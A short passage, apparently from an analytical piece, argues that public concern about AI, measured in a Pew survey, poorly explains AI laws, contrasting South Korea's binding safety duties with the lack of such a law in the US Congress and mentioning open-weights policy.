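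The same explanation does not fit South Korea well. Only 16 per cent of its people were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's survey, yet its parliament imposed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, but Congress has passed no such law. South Korean legislators risked little, because the duties reportedly applied to no existing model. American supporters of regulation face a president who can veto their bills and an industry that can pay for campaigns against them.

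Opinion is an even weaker guide to policy on open weights, since the survey questions described here don't mention them.
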